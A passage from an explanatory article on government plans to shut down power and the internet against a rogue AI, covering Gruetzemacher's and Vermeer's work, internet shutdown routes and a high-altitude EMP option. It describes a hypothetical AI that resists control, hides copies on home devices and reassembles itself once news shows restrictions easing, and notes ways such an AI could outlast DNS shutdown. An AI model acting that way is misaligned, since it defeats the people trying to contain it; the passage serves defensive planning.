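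He recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents such as a runaway interaction between many AI systems. If an AI were resisting control, officials would impose stronger measures step by step and keep each in place until they were confident the threat was gone.

Deciding when to end the shutdown may be the hardest part. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides parts of itself on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when reports show that people are relaxing the restrictions. If the shutdown ends too early, the AI could therefore return, having learned from its first attempt.

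People's supplies limit how long the search for hidden copies of the AI can last. If hospitals have fuel for two weeks, officials will have to restore power in about two weeks, whether or not they have finished searching. Extra food, medicine and local power would give them more time. Cold War planners, by contrast, estimated how long fallout would keep people inside and then stocked enough food for that period. Neither Swiss household stocks nor the American 30-day continuity plans were meant for a national shutdown with no end date.

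Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. He argues that a measure is justified once the AI's damage is about as great as the damage the measure would cause. Preparation reduces the damage from the measure, so leaders could act earlier. It might also deter an AI, if the AI was weighing the risk of a shutdown and believed that people would carry one out.

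A similar argument was controversial in the Cold War, when critics feared that civil defense would make leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. Better preparation might likewise make officials more willing to shut down power on a false alarm. But it would also reduce the harm from that mistake, and officials would be cutting off their own country. On balance, this is a good reason to prepare, as long as officials don't use the preparations as an excuse to act on weak evidence.

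Gruetzemacher doubts that existing government plans would cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure. He points to the record of continuity planning, although he cites only one history of the subject. The September 11 attacks give his view some support, since missing telephone numbers delayed the response even though the networks were working.

Shutting down the internet would be difficult. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three ways to do it. Officials could withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks, but they would need control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. They could shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. American organizations run nine of the 12 groups of these servers, but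 stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Officials could also disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet, but there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 such buildings.

Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest network buildings and key groups of cables might disrupt most internet traffic. This would slow an AI's spread without removing the AI, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet. An old-fashioned emergency radio network that carries short text messages could pass orders between cities, but not the software and data that technicians would need to inspect millions of devices.

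Vermeer and Gruetzemacher are not fully independent sources, since Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it. Other planning is also recent. According to Gruetzemacher, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on preparing and coordinating organizations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which players advised the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can reveal gaps in a plan, but not whether a real shutdown would work.

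### An electromagnetic pulse against the AI

The most extreme shutdown Vermeer considers is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth. Its main attraction is that the United States could act quickly, without waiting for other countries to agree. A peak field of 50,000 volts per meter would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long, enough to destroy small components.

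But a single explosion produces a field near that peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

Buildings would protect much of the target. Metal siding without windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer expects the construction of large computing centers to reduce it significantly too. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers, but people depend on the grid at least as much as an AI does. Using the pulse would be disastrous if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, since people would have destroyed the equipment they needed to fight it.

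Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable. He told Vox that people suggest "wild options" for stopping a dangerous AI as if they were workable.

A command post shielded to the American military standard would have a good chance of surviving such an attack, because the shielding would reduce a field of 50,000 volts per meter outside to about 5 inside. The staff would keep their computers and generators, but most of the networks and power stations they would want to direct might be disabled. They would also need to be sure that the AI was not already in their computers, because the shield would protect it too.

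Other governments might see the launches as the start of a nuclear attack, and Vermeer warns that they could retaliate in kind. The high-altitude explosions would cause little local fallout, but retaliatory warheads that struck the ground would cause a great deal. Ordinary people would then need fallout shelters, which a government planning to use a pulse would have to prepare beforehand.
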